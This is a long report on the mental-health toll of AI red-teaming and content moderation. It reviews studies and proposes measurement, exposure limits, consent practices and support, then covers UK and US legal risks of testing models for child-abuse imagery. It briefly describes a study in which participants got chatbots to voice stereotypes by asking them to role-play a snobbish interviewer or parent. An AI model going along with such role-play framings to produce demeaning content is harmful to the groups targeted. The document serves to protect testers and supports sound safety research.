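The best-known explanation for how the work could cause harm is repeated exposure to disturbing material. People can learn to fear something by watching it hurt others, which is useful when they learn from a news report to avoid a dangerous road junction. The same process may leave a moderator with intrusive memories, which are unwanted thoughts or images that come back outside work. Under the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events can contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even through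 a screen if the exposure is part of someone's job. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never develop PTSD.

Moral injury works through guilt and shame. A red-teamer who persuades a model to explain how to groom a child has hurt nobody and may have helped to protect children, but can still feel that they took part in something vile. Pendse and colleagues connect this to an older psychological theory that people become distressed when they fall short of who they think they should be. Moderators can suffer moral injury too, for example if they feel they failed to prevent abuse they saw on screen.

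Workers may also come to confuse their own identity with the role. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the "loss of self" that some undercover police officers experience after regularly breaking rules for a good cause. It differs from moral injury in that the worker is troubled by what they might be rather than by what they did. Some moderators have told researchers they felt that being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them. Red-teamers who are praised for thinking like an abuser have even more reason to worry about this.

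An employer needs to know whether the harm comes mostly from seeing disturbing material or from the roles red-teamers play. If it comes mostly from exposure, the people who see the most disturbing material should be worst affected, whoever produced it. If it comes mostly from the role, a red-teamer might suffer after a few hours of writing as an abuser, and a questionnaire about anxiety and depression might not pick up the shame.

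### Hurting someone who isn't real

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can cause stress even though red-teamers know they are talking to a program. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study from the early 1960s. Milgram's experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and the participants believed the shocks were real. Slater and colleagues replaced that person with a virtual woman. Their participants knew she wasn't real, but still showed stress and anxiety in their bodies and behaviour. Participants who could communicate with her only through text had weaker physical reactions, but their stress was still significantly above its starting level.

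The text version is the most relevant to red-teaming, since most red-teamers type to a chatbot. It is good evidence that knowing an agent is unreal doesn't completely protect people from stress. But the experiment measured people's reactions to a short task, which are very different from guilt or nightmares months later. The participants were also hurting the virtual woman herself, whereas a red-teamer's model doesn't cry out and is more often asked to describe or plan harm to somebody else.

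Pendse and colleagues also cite research on lasting effects. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen, and slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. The victims in both cases were real, but red-teamers could plausibly experience a milder version of these effects. Neither the experiment nor the research on killing shows that they do.

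### The survey of 188 moderators

In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues reported that 34.6% of the 188 moderators they surveyed, about 65 people, scored in the moderate-to-severe range for distress. Pendse and colleagues later wrote that 93.1% of the moderators in this survey, about 175 people, had "moderate to severe levels of persistent mental distress". They seem to have counted everyone except the 6.9% in the healthy range as moderately to severely distressed.

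"Persistent" is also wrong, or at least unsupported, because Spence and colleagues surveyed each person only once, using the CORE-10, a ten-question scale that asks about the past week. The most useful figure in the original is probably that 53% scored above the cut-off for a likely clinical problem, which is worrying even without exaggeration.

The sample may not be typical, because participants came through professional networks and social media and passed the survey on to colleagues. Distressed moderators might have been more eager to respond, or too exhausted to do so. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, later surveyed moderators at a single international company and found moderate-to-severe distress in over a quarter of them. This suggests that the first result wasn't only due to how participants were recruited.

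Moderators who saw distressing content daily were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. When Spence and colleagues controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks, this link was no longer statistically significant. Good working conditions may protect people, but distressed people may also judge their colleagues more harshly. A survey that asks everyone once can't distinguish between these explanations.

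### Moderators in clinical interviews

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used more thorough methods in *I've Seen Enough*. They first gave questionnaires to 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. The moderators reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in the past two weeks.

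That study had no comparison group, so Gauthier and colleagues ran a smaller study near Seattle that compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Each participant filled in questionnaires and had an interview with a trained assessor, and licensed psychologists supervised the diagnoses.

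| Measure | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

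In both groups, the questionnaires identified many more probable cases than the interviews confirmed. Five moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but only one met the criteria in the interview. The other four may still have had distressing symptoms, since people can have these without a diagnosis. But "26% above the cut-off" doesn't mean that 26% have PTSD.

Gauthier and colleagues emphasise that the moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is based on three moderators with a disorder and no one in the comparison group. If the three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

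The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as considerably more severe, though the average was only five or six points out of 80. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had been through a qualifying traumatic experience. That included all the moderators but only one comparison worker. The other 25 apparently counted as zero, regardless of any other distress they had.

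The difference in past depression is larger and harder to dismiss, but some of those episodes could have happened before the person became a moderator. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess anyone before the job began, and that their results don't prove moderation causes mental illness. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders, although the moderators still had higher PTSD ratings.

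Hours of exposure did not clearly predict symptoms in either sample. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers had set limits, so there was little variation to study. The result is therefore not evidence that eight hours would be as safe as three. The strongest predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". This may help identify who needs support, but it is weak evidence about causes, because such thoughts are also a common part of depression.

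### What is known about red-teamers

Gillespie et al. and Pendse et al. both cite Zhang et al. for moral injury among red-teamers. Pendse et al. add poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance (constant alertness to danger). The evidence comes from only nine red-teamers in the survey and seven among the 22 people interviewed. Only one of those seven did no other work. The three papers also share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so they are closer to one source than to three independent ones. They show that some red-teamers suffer these harms, but not how many.

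Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They used no mental-health scale and had no comparison group. More than half the participants had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers. Participants described the work as mentally exhausting, especially labelling large numbers of violent or pornographic images. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One man said he and his colleagues had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and some red-teamers felt they were adding to one another's distress.

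Ren and colleagues conclude that red-teaming generative AI is psychologically riskier than red-teaming ordinary software. This is probably true for people who handle disturbing images, since few software testers have to look at them. But their interviews don't measure the difference in risk, and labelling images is closer to content moderation than to playing an attacker.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured people before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants had studied at universities outside Seoul, whose students many South Koreans regard as inferior. For 45 minutes, they tried to get chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves, often by asking the chatbot to play a snobbish interviewer or parent. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

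Distress and negative emotions each rose by about one standard deviation. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and had a lower opinion of their group's standing, while their personal self-esteem and positive emotions hardly changed. Five participants had reactions worrying enough that the researchers recommended further support. One had a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or began to doubt their future.

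Some of the interviews fit the idea that playing the attacker is a burden in itself. One participant felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination, and hesitated because the prompts went against their values. Another felt ashamed of having tried to make a chatbot agree that they were inferior, even though all their attacks failed. But participants were attacking their own group, so the results may not apply to someone who writes as a terrorist and has no personal connection to the victims.

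### Red-teamers who liked the work

The best-known evidence against harm comes from Anthropic's early project with several hundred crowdworkers. Anthropic asked them about their well-being, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the workers mostly felt positive about the task. Many of the participants in Korea also enjoyed outwitting the chatbot and hoped their work would protect others. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again.

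People can have these positive reactions and still be harmed. One participant in Korea was hurt by the chatbot's answers and also proud of having obtained them. The group's negative emotions rose while its positive emotions stayed level, so an employer who asked only whether people found the work rewarding would have missed the change. Still, the positive reports are a good reason not to assume that red-teaming harms everyone who does it.

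Selection may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of being at risk, so their results probably understate the harm that would occur if anyone could take part. On crowdwork platforms, people can usually stop doing tasks they dislike, so the workers who remain are those who mind the tasks least.

In ordinary jobs, selection continues after hiring, so a survey of the current team would miss people who left because of the work. An engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company had gradually given the red-teaming of AI pornography to women, after men who were uncomfortable with it left or moved to other work. Her male predecessor said that the job had affected his sex life, and resigned.

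A survey of current team members can understate how many people the work has distressed. Suppose that 100 people start red-teaming and 30 become seriously distressed. Half of those 30 leave, along with a tenth of the other 70. The team now has 15 distressed members out of 78, so a survey would show a rate of 19% instead of 30%.

Short exposure can lead a study to overstate or understate harm. Kim and colleagues gave the second set of questionnaires immediately after the task and before a meditation break, when distress was probably near its highest. It may have faded by the evening. But a single session or a few short crowdwork tasks can't reveal harm that takes months to develop.

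Confidentiality agreements make professional red-teamers harder to study, because some can't say what they tested or who employed them. Zhang and colleagues collected no information about employers in order to protect participants, so they couldn't compare companies. The professionals who speak publicly may be those with the worst experiences or the most freedom to talk.

Secrecy may also add to the distress. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with more people had fewer symptoms of depression. Among those with a history of trauma, they also had fewer symptoms of PTSD. The link did not appear in the smaller American sample, and it could partly arise because depressed people often withdraw from friends.

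### How an employer could measure the harm

An employer can find out much more than these studies did, because it knows who is about to start the work. It should take a baseline measurement before each person's first disturbing assignment. If a red-teamer has trouble sleeping six months later, researchers can then check whether the problem is new. The baseline shouldn't be part of the hiring decision, or applicants will have a strong reason to hide their symptoms.

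Developers and red-teamers should answer the same questions again, perhaps after one month and then every three months. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) followed moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months, so long-term measurement is practical. Besides depression and PTSD, the questions should cover intrusive memories, sleep, guilt and shame. Clinicians should interview the people with high scores and a random sample of the others, because the Seattle study showed how much questionnaire and interview results can differ.

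Workers will answer questions about their mental health honestly only if their manager can't see the answers. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring well-being can become surveillance, and that an employer takes on legal risk if it finds serious harm. An outside research group could hold the data, give each worker their own results and send the employer only group averages. Averages offer little protection in a very small team, such as the red team of four interns that Ren and colleagues describe, because the manager could easily guess who had lowered the score.

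A comparison group helps to separate the effects of the content from those of deadlines, low pay or events outside work. Good candidates are employees with similar contracts and hours who test the same models on harmless tasks. The researcher can then calculate

effect of the work ≈ change among red-teamers − change in the comparison group

Suppose average distress rises from 8 to 13 points among red-teamers during a product launch, and from 8 to 11 among colleagues who test the model's coding. Only about two of the red-teamers' five additional points are likely to come from the red-teaming, since their colleagues' distress rose by three points without it.

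To find out whether playing the attacker does extra harm, an employer would also need a group that reads the same harmful answers without eliciting them. The employer could randomly assign volunteers to either task. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so the claim that red-teaming is worse than moderation remains untested.

Finally, the researchers should contact people after they leave, for example six and twelve months later. Moderators have reported problems that lasted long after the work ended, and a survey of current staff is likely to miss people who leave because of distress. A company that uses contractors would have to arrange this with its vendors in advance and make clear that confidentiality agreements don't prevent former workers from answering.

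| Study | Baseline before the work | Repeated measures | Comparison group | Follow-up after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 188 moderators | No | No | No | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international sample | No | No | No | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues, American sample | No | Twice, three months apart | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
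| Kim and colleagues | Yes, for a single session | Before and after the session | No | No |

Most companies have too few red-teamers to study this well on their own. A researcher would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious distress from 15% to 30%. The red teams that Ren and colleagues describe had between 4 and 50 members, so several companies would have to pool their data.

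There are enough human-feedback contractors for a large study. Anthropic's platforms had roughly 50,000 in a single year, so a random sample of one per cent would include 500 people. Many of them may never see anything disturbing, but a study of that size could show how many do, and whether their mental health is worse than that of the others.

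## Designing the work to reduce psychological harm

Employers can reduce how much disturbing material red-teamers see without first finding out how many of them it harms. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this on moderators, crowdworkers and journalists, but hardly any on red-teamers, so managers have to use measures from those other jobs and monitor how well they work.

It makes sense to decide what people need to see before deciding how to support them. If 50 images would answer a question but the manager assigns 500, a counsellor may help with the consequences, but the tester will still have seen 450 images unnecessarily.

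### Removing needless exposure

The easiest measure is to stop testing once the answer is clear. If a model writes a graphic torture scene in nine of its first ten attempts, the developer knows that the model's refusals are failing, and reading forty more scenes would add little information. A manager can also choose the mildest form of the material that still answers the question. Someone testing whether a voice model will make threats can read a transcript instead of listening to the audio, unless tone of voice matters. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators already make material milder by shrinking images and turning off the sound.

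Filters can make images less vivid but may also hide what the worker needs to see. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had crowdworkers sort sexual, violent and safe images under six conditions. Some saw the images clearly, and some saw a blur they couldn't change. Others could lift a strong blur by moving a slider, clicking on part of the image, or hovering over it.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel burned out by this work |
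|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 32% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 16% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 46% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 21% |

Fixed blur therefore reduced accuracy considerably. The small differences for the three adjustable designs could easily be due to chance, and none of the designs significantly changed how long the task took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version, which significantly lowered emotional exhaustion. But each person judged only nine images, three of them safe, and then imagined doing the work as a job, so the study is weak evidence about people who do it for months.

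In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tried greyscale and blur in one of Google's live review queues. According to Das and colleagues, reviewers felt more positive with greyscale and still caught the most violent images, but blur irritated them.

Filters that redraw an image may keep more useful detail than blurring it. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, showed filtered and original images to 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a grey drawing reduced negative feelings by about 30%, and 97% of participants could still tell what the image showed, compared with 7% for full blur. A painting-style filter reduced negative feelings by 38%, but fewer people understood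 the image and some found the result disturbing in a different way. The filters are hard to rank from these figures because each was applied to a different photograph. Participants also rated both versions, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

It is less clear that filters prevent lasting effects. In experiments with several hundred people doing simulated moderation, fixed blur and greyscale did not reduce anxiety, low mood or intrusive memories, perhaps because people imagined the details they couldn't see. This could be a particular problem for red-teamers, because someone who has just asked an image model for a mutilated body knows what is behind the blur. The filter is probably more useful to a colleague who grades the results without having written the prompts. It doesn't help with text, where the harm comes from the meaning.

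### Automating the repetition

Software can write hostile prompts, send them to a model and sort the answers. Ren and colleagues note that some companies adopted such software because people can't test every topic by hand.

The usual objection to automated tests is that they miss problems people find. Kim and colleagues make a good case for this with stereotypes, which can sound neutral or even kind to anyone they don't describe. They cite research in which people rated the same conversations as more harmful when the stereotypes concerned their own group. An automated grader trained on outsiders' ratings would probably underrate the harm too.

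This is a reason to keep people involved in inventing attacks and judging subtle answers, but they don't have to repeat each attack hundreds of times. Suppose a tester tries one kind of attack 40 times and the model refuses every time. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% (with 95% confidence), because

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

Bringing that limit down to 1% takes 299 failed attempts, which software can make overnight from the tester's 40 examples. The amount the tools miss will change as they improve, so a manager could have people independently test a small random share of the topics and compare the results.

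Automation can also make the remaining work worse. Pendse and colleagues warn that red-teamers may be left with the strangest and most disturbing content, which the tools handle badly. For example, suppose a reviewer has 1,000 answers to read, 200 of them disturbing, and software takes over the 800 harmless answers and the 100 most obvious disturbing ones. The reviewer now reads half as many disturbing answers, but reads nothing else. If the manager then assigns more disturbing answers until the reviewer is back to 1,000, the reviewer will read five times as many as before the software was introduced. Exposure therefore falls only if the manager also cuts the reviewer's hours.

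Some of the exposure may move to other people, since someone has to label the examples that many classifiers learn from. Das and colleagues mention a project in which even labelling news articles gave people nightmares.

### Warning people and asking for consent

Once managers know what workers will have to see, they can tell the workers. Crowdworkers often don't get this information. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowd tasks involving sensitive content, 16 of them in industry. Nine had designed tasks in which workers try to provoke harmful answers from a model.

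Designers had no common standard for warnings. Some named the content and the feelings it might provoke, such as fear and depression. Others thought an accurate job description was enough, or added keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to infer the rest. One used the phrase "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what the material was. Another said they had presented a study of people's concerns as a request for opinions about a computer system.

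Designers often left details out of their warnings because they worried that these would influence the answers or deter people. One avoided a platform's filters because the task needed people who would react to the content. These concerns are legitimate in some experiments, where a warning about bias may lead people to look for it. They are much weaker in red-teaming, since testers have to know what harm they are trying to elicit. Poor warnings can also damage the data. One designer got more answers that were short and vague after failing to prepare people properly.

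Workers had few ways to correct a bad warning. One designer had stopped asking for feedback because they thought workers exaggerated. On another designer's platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end, so workers who left early because the content upset them never saw it. A worker told a third designer in a comment that the content had given him PTSD. Some companies had guidelines on warnings, but one designer said nothing would happen to a colleague who ignored them.

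In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 representatives of crowd platforms. Workers wanted to know what the images would contain and how severe they would be. They also wanted platforms to enforce their stated preferences, and some wanted to be able to skip parts of a task or stop with partial pay. The two studies share most of their authors and relied on volunteers, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

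The participants suggested several improvements, none of which the researchers tested:

- filters for particular kinds of content, instead of one switch for everything "sensitive"
- a stated likelihood of seeing harmful material, such as 1 in 100
- harmless questions as an alternative to disturbing ones
- software that suggests a warning, which the task designer can edit
- partial pay for people who stop because of the content
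- payment for detailed feedback

If a stated 1 in 100 chance of harmful content applies to each item, a worker who goes through 300 items has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. "Expect about three violent images in this task" would be clearer than the odds, which sound small.

A platform representative suggested letting workers replace one harmful question with five harmless ones for the same pay. If every question takes a minute, a worker who refuses a harmful question does four extra minutes of unpaid work each time. A fairer alternative would take as long as the task it replaces.

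Extra pay raises a similar problem. Some task designers feared that higher rates would draw in people who would otherwise avoid the work to protect themselves. One suggested not advertising the extra money, but that would make consent less informed, because pay is part of what people are agreeing to. Several workers thought $30 to $50 an hour would be appropriate, and one was earning $12.50. An employer can remove much of the pressure to accept disturbing tasks by paying everyone on a project the same higher rate, including those who turn them down.

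Consent at the start isn't enough, because people don't always know their limits. One worker didn't realize they never wanted to see someone being injured until they saw it in a task. Another had to finish a task they found too stressful. One task designer told workers they could leave at any time without negative consequences, but leaving meant losing their pay, so anyone who needed the money was hardly free to leave.

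Kim and colleagues took more care than most of these designers. Their recruitment notice warned that the study might contain offensive material about applicants' education. They also gave counselling information to applicants they excluded as at risk. Screening would work less well in hiring, where applicants may hide their symptoms. An employer could instead let people complete a checklist privately and choose another assignment without explaining why.

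A warning won't necessarily make the content easier to bear. Qian and colleagues note in the second study that some warnings may increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people with a history of trauma. A warning helps mainly by giving people the chance to decline, so there has to be other work for them to do.

### Limiting and varying the work

Pendse and colleagues looked at how other professions cope with work that resembles parts of red-teaming. Actors play unpleasant characters, therapists think about harm all day, conflict photographers document it, and moderators review it repeatedly. Five of the practices Pendse and colleagues recommend are especially relevant to planning a project. They cite no tests of these five practices on red-teamers, and for the original professions they mostly cite professional advice and experience, not trials.

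| Practice | Where it comes from | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Personal exposure limits | Conflict photographers | Proposed for red-teamers; professional advice in journalism |
| Varied caseloads | Social workers | Proposed for red-teamers; recommended by researchers who studied social workers |
| Leaving the role | Actors | Proposed for red-teamers; actors use it routinely |
| Group debriefing | Actors | Proposed for red-teamers; surveys of moderators link talking to colleagues with less distress |
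| Separate work profiles | Actors' separate rooms for leaving a role | Proposed only |

Photographers who set personal limits on their exposure to disturbing material think of it as radiation, which does more harm as the dose increases. Each photographer writes down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, body and sense of purpose. The signs may include drinking more, feeling sick or starting to doubt that the work matters. Photographers cut down their exposure when these signs appear.

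This method can fail because people can stop noticing their own warning signs. A task designer in the second Qian study worried that the work was numbing, and one worker said they were now used to it. A red-teamer might take numbness as a sign that they can handle more. A fixed daily maximum protects people who miss their warning signs, and personal limits can be lower. Nobody knows what the maximum should be, so any figure is a cautious guess that the employer should be ready to lower.

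Social workers can wear out emotionally when they see the same kind of case all day and use only a few of their skills. Varied caseloads are meant to prevent this. Similarly, a red-teamer who spends the morning on violent prompts could spend the afternoon testing whether the model gives wrong tax advice. The variety has to include harmless work, because switching from prompts about torture to prompts about child abuse doesn't give the red-teamer a rest.

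### Support during the work

Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients for medical students and began to have similar symptoms in their own lives. After a performance, actors use a routine to remind themselves who they are apart from the character. One technique is to imagine the character as a separate person, even a friend. A red-teamer who has imitated a terrorist could use the same technique without imagining the terrorist as a friend.

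In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), practitioners described the attacker as a third-person character instead of writing in the first person, and noticed that this gave them some psychological distance. It is not yet known whether this reduces distress. Researchers could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning testers to write "I want to hurt my neighbour" or to describe a character who does.

Actors also like to leave a role behind in a separate room. Many red-teamers work from home, so Pendse and colleagues suggest a separate computer profile, username and chat application for the work. Closing the profile marks the end of the session, and keeping the work separate prevents a violent test result from popping up while the tester is messaging a friend.

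In a group debriefing, red-teamers discuss which attacks worked and how it felt to play the attacker and succeed. The aim is to show them that others feel uneasy too, and that doing the job well doesn't make them bad people. Some of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed felt that they added to one another's distress, so it may be better to discuss reactions without describing the content again. Debriefings should be voluntary, and the manager should not attend. Pendse and colleagues also suggest meetings between red-teamers from different companies, since confidentiality agreements may not stop them from discussing their feelings. The employer should confirm in writing that this is allowed.

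Counselling is the support that companies most often mention. In one survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had mental health services available. Using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress, but the people who sought counselling may have been the most distressed to begin with. In other research, some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared being reported to the company, and others because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. An employer could ease both concerns by offering an independent service with experience of such work, paid peer supporters who have done the job, or writing exercises for people who don't want to talk.

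Critics complain that wellness programmes leave the workload unchanged, and *Awe versus aww* gives this objection some support. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 unpleasant, invented social media posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures were a small intervention compared with the exposure, and the accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of their benefit. People who had been moderators for longer had stronger negative experiences, though this finding is a correlation.

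Managers can also unintentionally undo the benefit of a break by keeping the same quota. If a tester has to produce 60 attacks a day, a half-hour meditation session leaves less time for the same 60. A manager who adds a support measure should therefore lower the target by at least the amount of work testers would have done in that time. Das and colleagues cite moderators who found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota.

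Pendse and colleagues also recommend presenting red-teaming as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of the people it would affect. Moderators do seem to feel better when they know they have helped someone. The idea is less attractive if a company offers it in place of shorter hours or secure contracts, and Pendse and colleagues argue that structural changes need to accompany coping strategies.

### Following up afterwards

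When a project ends, the employer can tell red-teamers which weaknesses the developer fixed because of their work. This takes little effort and gives them evidence that the unpleasant hours were useful. If the developer fixed nothing, the manager should at least explain why.

People who stopped early also need support. Workers in the design sessions wanted a reply when they reported a bad warning, and one said that getting a reply made them feel "heard and sane". Another thought listing an outside helpline was an empty gesture, because nobody would ring it and the people who set the task should provide the help. An employer could name a person to contact, pay for a set number of counselling sessions, and keep both available for several months after a contract ends. Employers should pay for feedback but keep it optional, since a worker may be too upset to write it straight away.

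### An illustration: two weeks of testing for violent content

The following plan is invented, and its limits are judgments that no study has validated. Four testers have ten eight-hour working days to find out whether a chatbot will write graphic violence or threats.

| Days | Disturbing work per person | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Briefing, consent, private questionnaire, setting up separate profiles |
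| 2–4 | 2 hours a day | Harmless tests and preparing automated ones |
| 5 | None | Voluntary group debriefing, reviewing results as summaries |
| 6–8 | 2 hours a day | Harmless tests and checking the automated ones |
| 9–10 | None | Writing the report, second debriefing, arranging follow-up |

Each tester spends 12 of 80 paid hours on disturbing material. They work in half-hour sessions with at least 15 minutes between them, and finish the last one by 3 p.m. They then have 15 paid minutes to close the work profile and leave the role. The briefing describes the kinds of violence and gives mild examples, so that testers can decide whether they can bear to read torture scenes before they see one.

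A tester can refuse a prompt, a topic or all the violent work at any time without giving a reason. They still get full pay for the ten days and do harmless tests for the same number of hours. The refusal doesn't go into their performance review or affect whether they get the next contract.

Before and after each day's sessions, testers privately rate their distress from 0 to 10. Anyone whose score rises by three points, or who has intrusive memories or bad sleep on two nights, stops working with violent content and can speak to an independent clinician. They return to that work only if they want to and the clinician has no objection. The manager learns only that the tester is unavailable for it.

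If two of the four testers stop, testing with violent content pauses for everyone until someone outside the team has reviewed the plan. Testers stop trying a type of attack after three serious failures by the model, because engineers can start on a repair with that many. They also stop after 40 refusals, and software takes over the attempts.

The plan limits the four testers to 48 hours of disturbing work in total, down from the 180 they would do at five hours a day each for nine days. To write the old number of attacks, the same four testers would have to work almost four times as fast. Keeping the 180 hours under the new limit would take 15 testers, each with much less exposure, but it would expose 11 more people. Whether that is better depends on whether harm rises steadily with hours or sharply after some point, which nobody has established. The manager could instead automate more of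 the tests, cover fewer kinds of violence or ask for a later launch date.

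## Legal risks for testers and legal duties of employers

Testing whether a chatbot will write graphic violence is unpleasant but usually lawful. But someone who tests whether an image model will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime the first time it does. Someone who runs a hacking test may find that the agent they were supervising has broken into a stranger's computer.

### When a successful test is a crime

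The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal in the UK, even if AI generated them. A person who possesses such an image has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason, but this defence doesn't cover making one. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, someone who makes an image needs a narrower defence, such as proving that it was necessary for preventing or investigating crime. This puts red-teamers in an awkward position, because they find out that safeguards have failed by making such an image.

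Testers who work only with text still face legal risk. It is an offence to possess an item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, and a saved transcript of a chatbot giving such advice might qualify. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent.

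People who never run such a test may also face this risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that developers, company representatives and researchers who publish a model can face criminal liability for abuse images that others make with it.

### What became of the UK testing scheme

The UK announced a solution on 12 November 2025. An earlier clause of its crime bill would have allowed authorised testing only for child sexual abuse material. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images and advice on grooming.

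The scheme became law as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. These sections don't protect anyone by themselves. They only give ministers the power to create a defence, and a tester can't rely on it until four more things have happened:

1. Ministers write regulations that set out the defence.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.
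3. The Secretary of State authorises the tester.
4. The tester follows the conditions of the authorisation.

A company that generates an abuse image before then faces the same legal risk as it did in 2025. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the legislation, which the institute helped to shape, will allow authorised organisations to test under strict conditions. Ministers may charge fees, suspend an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

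The government also planned to set up a group of experts to oversee the testing, prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). Sections 111 and 112 mention neither the group nor the researchers' wellbeing, so any support will depend on the arrangements ministers make.

Since 29 June it has been a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, but this offence isn't on the list of those the defence can cover. A tester who adapts a model to see how easily it could become such a tool would have to rely on another defence, such as having taken all reasonable steps to prevent its use without people's consent. Ministers can add the offence to the list by regulation.

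The Act's new offence of making or possessing a tool for generating child abuse images is on the list but did not come into force at the same time. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose. But a red-teamer who retrains a model to test how easily an offender could do so takes the same steps as the offender and would need a defence.

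Under section 250 of the Act, prosecutors can also charge a company with an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority (Forbes Solicitors, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). If a research director approves an illegal image test, the company may be guilty too.

### Testing for abuse images in the United States

The constitutional protection of speech complicates US law, as Pfefferkorn (2024) examines in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real children. A later statute survives because it covers only images that are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal (*Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*). Federal prosecutors used it to charge a man who had used an image model to make such images of fictional children. A tester therefore can't assume that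 an image is legal just because the child doesn't exist.

The US had no federal protection for people who test models for child sexual abuse images, Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect testers from federal charges. Newser reported that in early 2026 Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, was still urging Congress to create a safe harbour. The US Senate has passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* to limit the liability of companies that store abuse material for the police, but storing this material is different from testing a model.

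Some testers use indirect methods instead. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, suggests presuming that a model able to draw both children and naked adults can combine the two. Testers can then check each ability separately without creating anything illegal. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show whether the model's safeguards would block a determined offender. Trying to remove one of the abilities may not work. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that, in preliminary results, a model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses after its developers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children.

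An engineer at Thorn said that when Thorn's models perform badly, staff have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to hold the material. The engineer said staff would do more red-teaming themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky.

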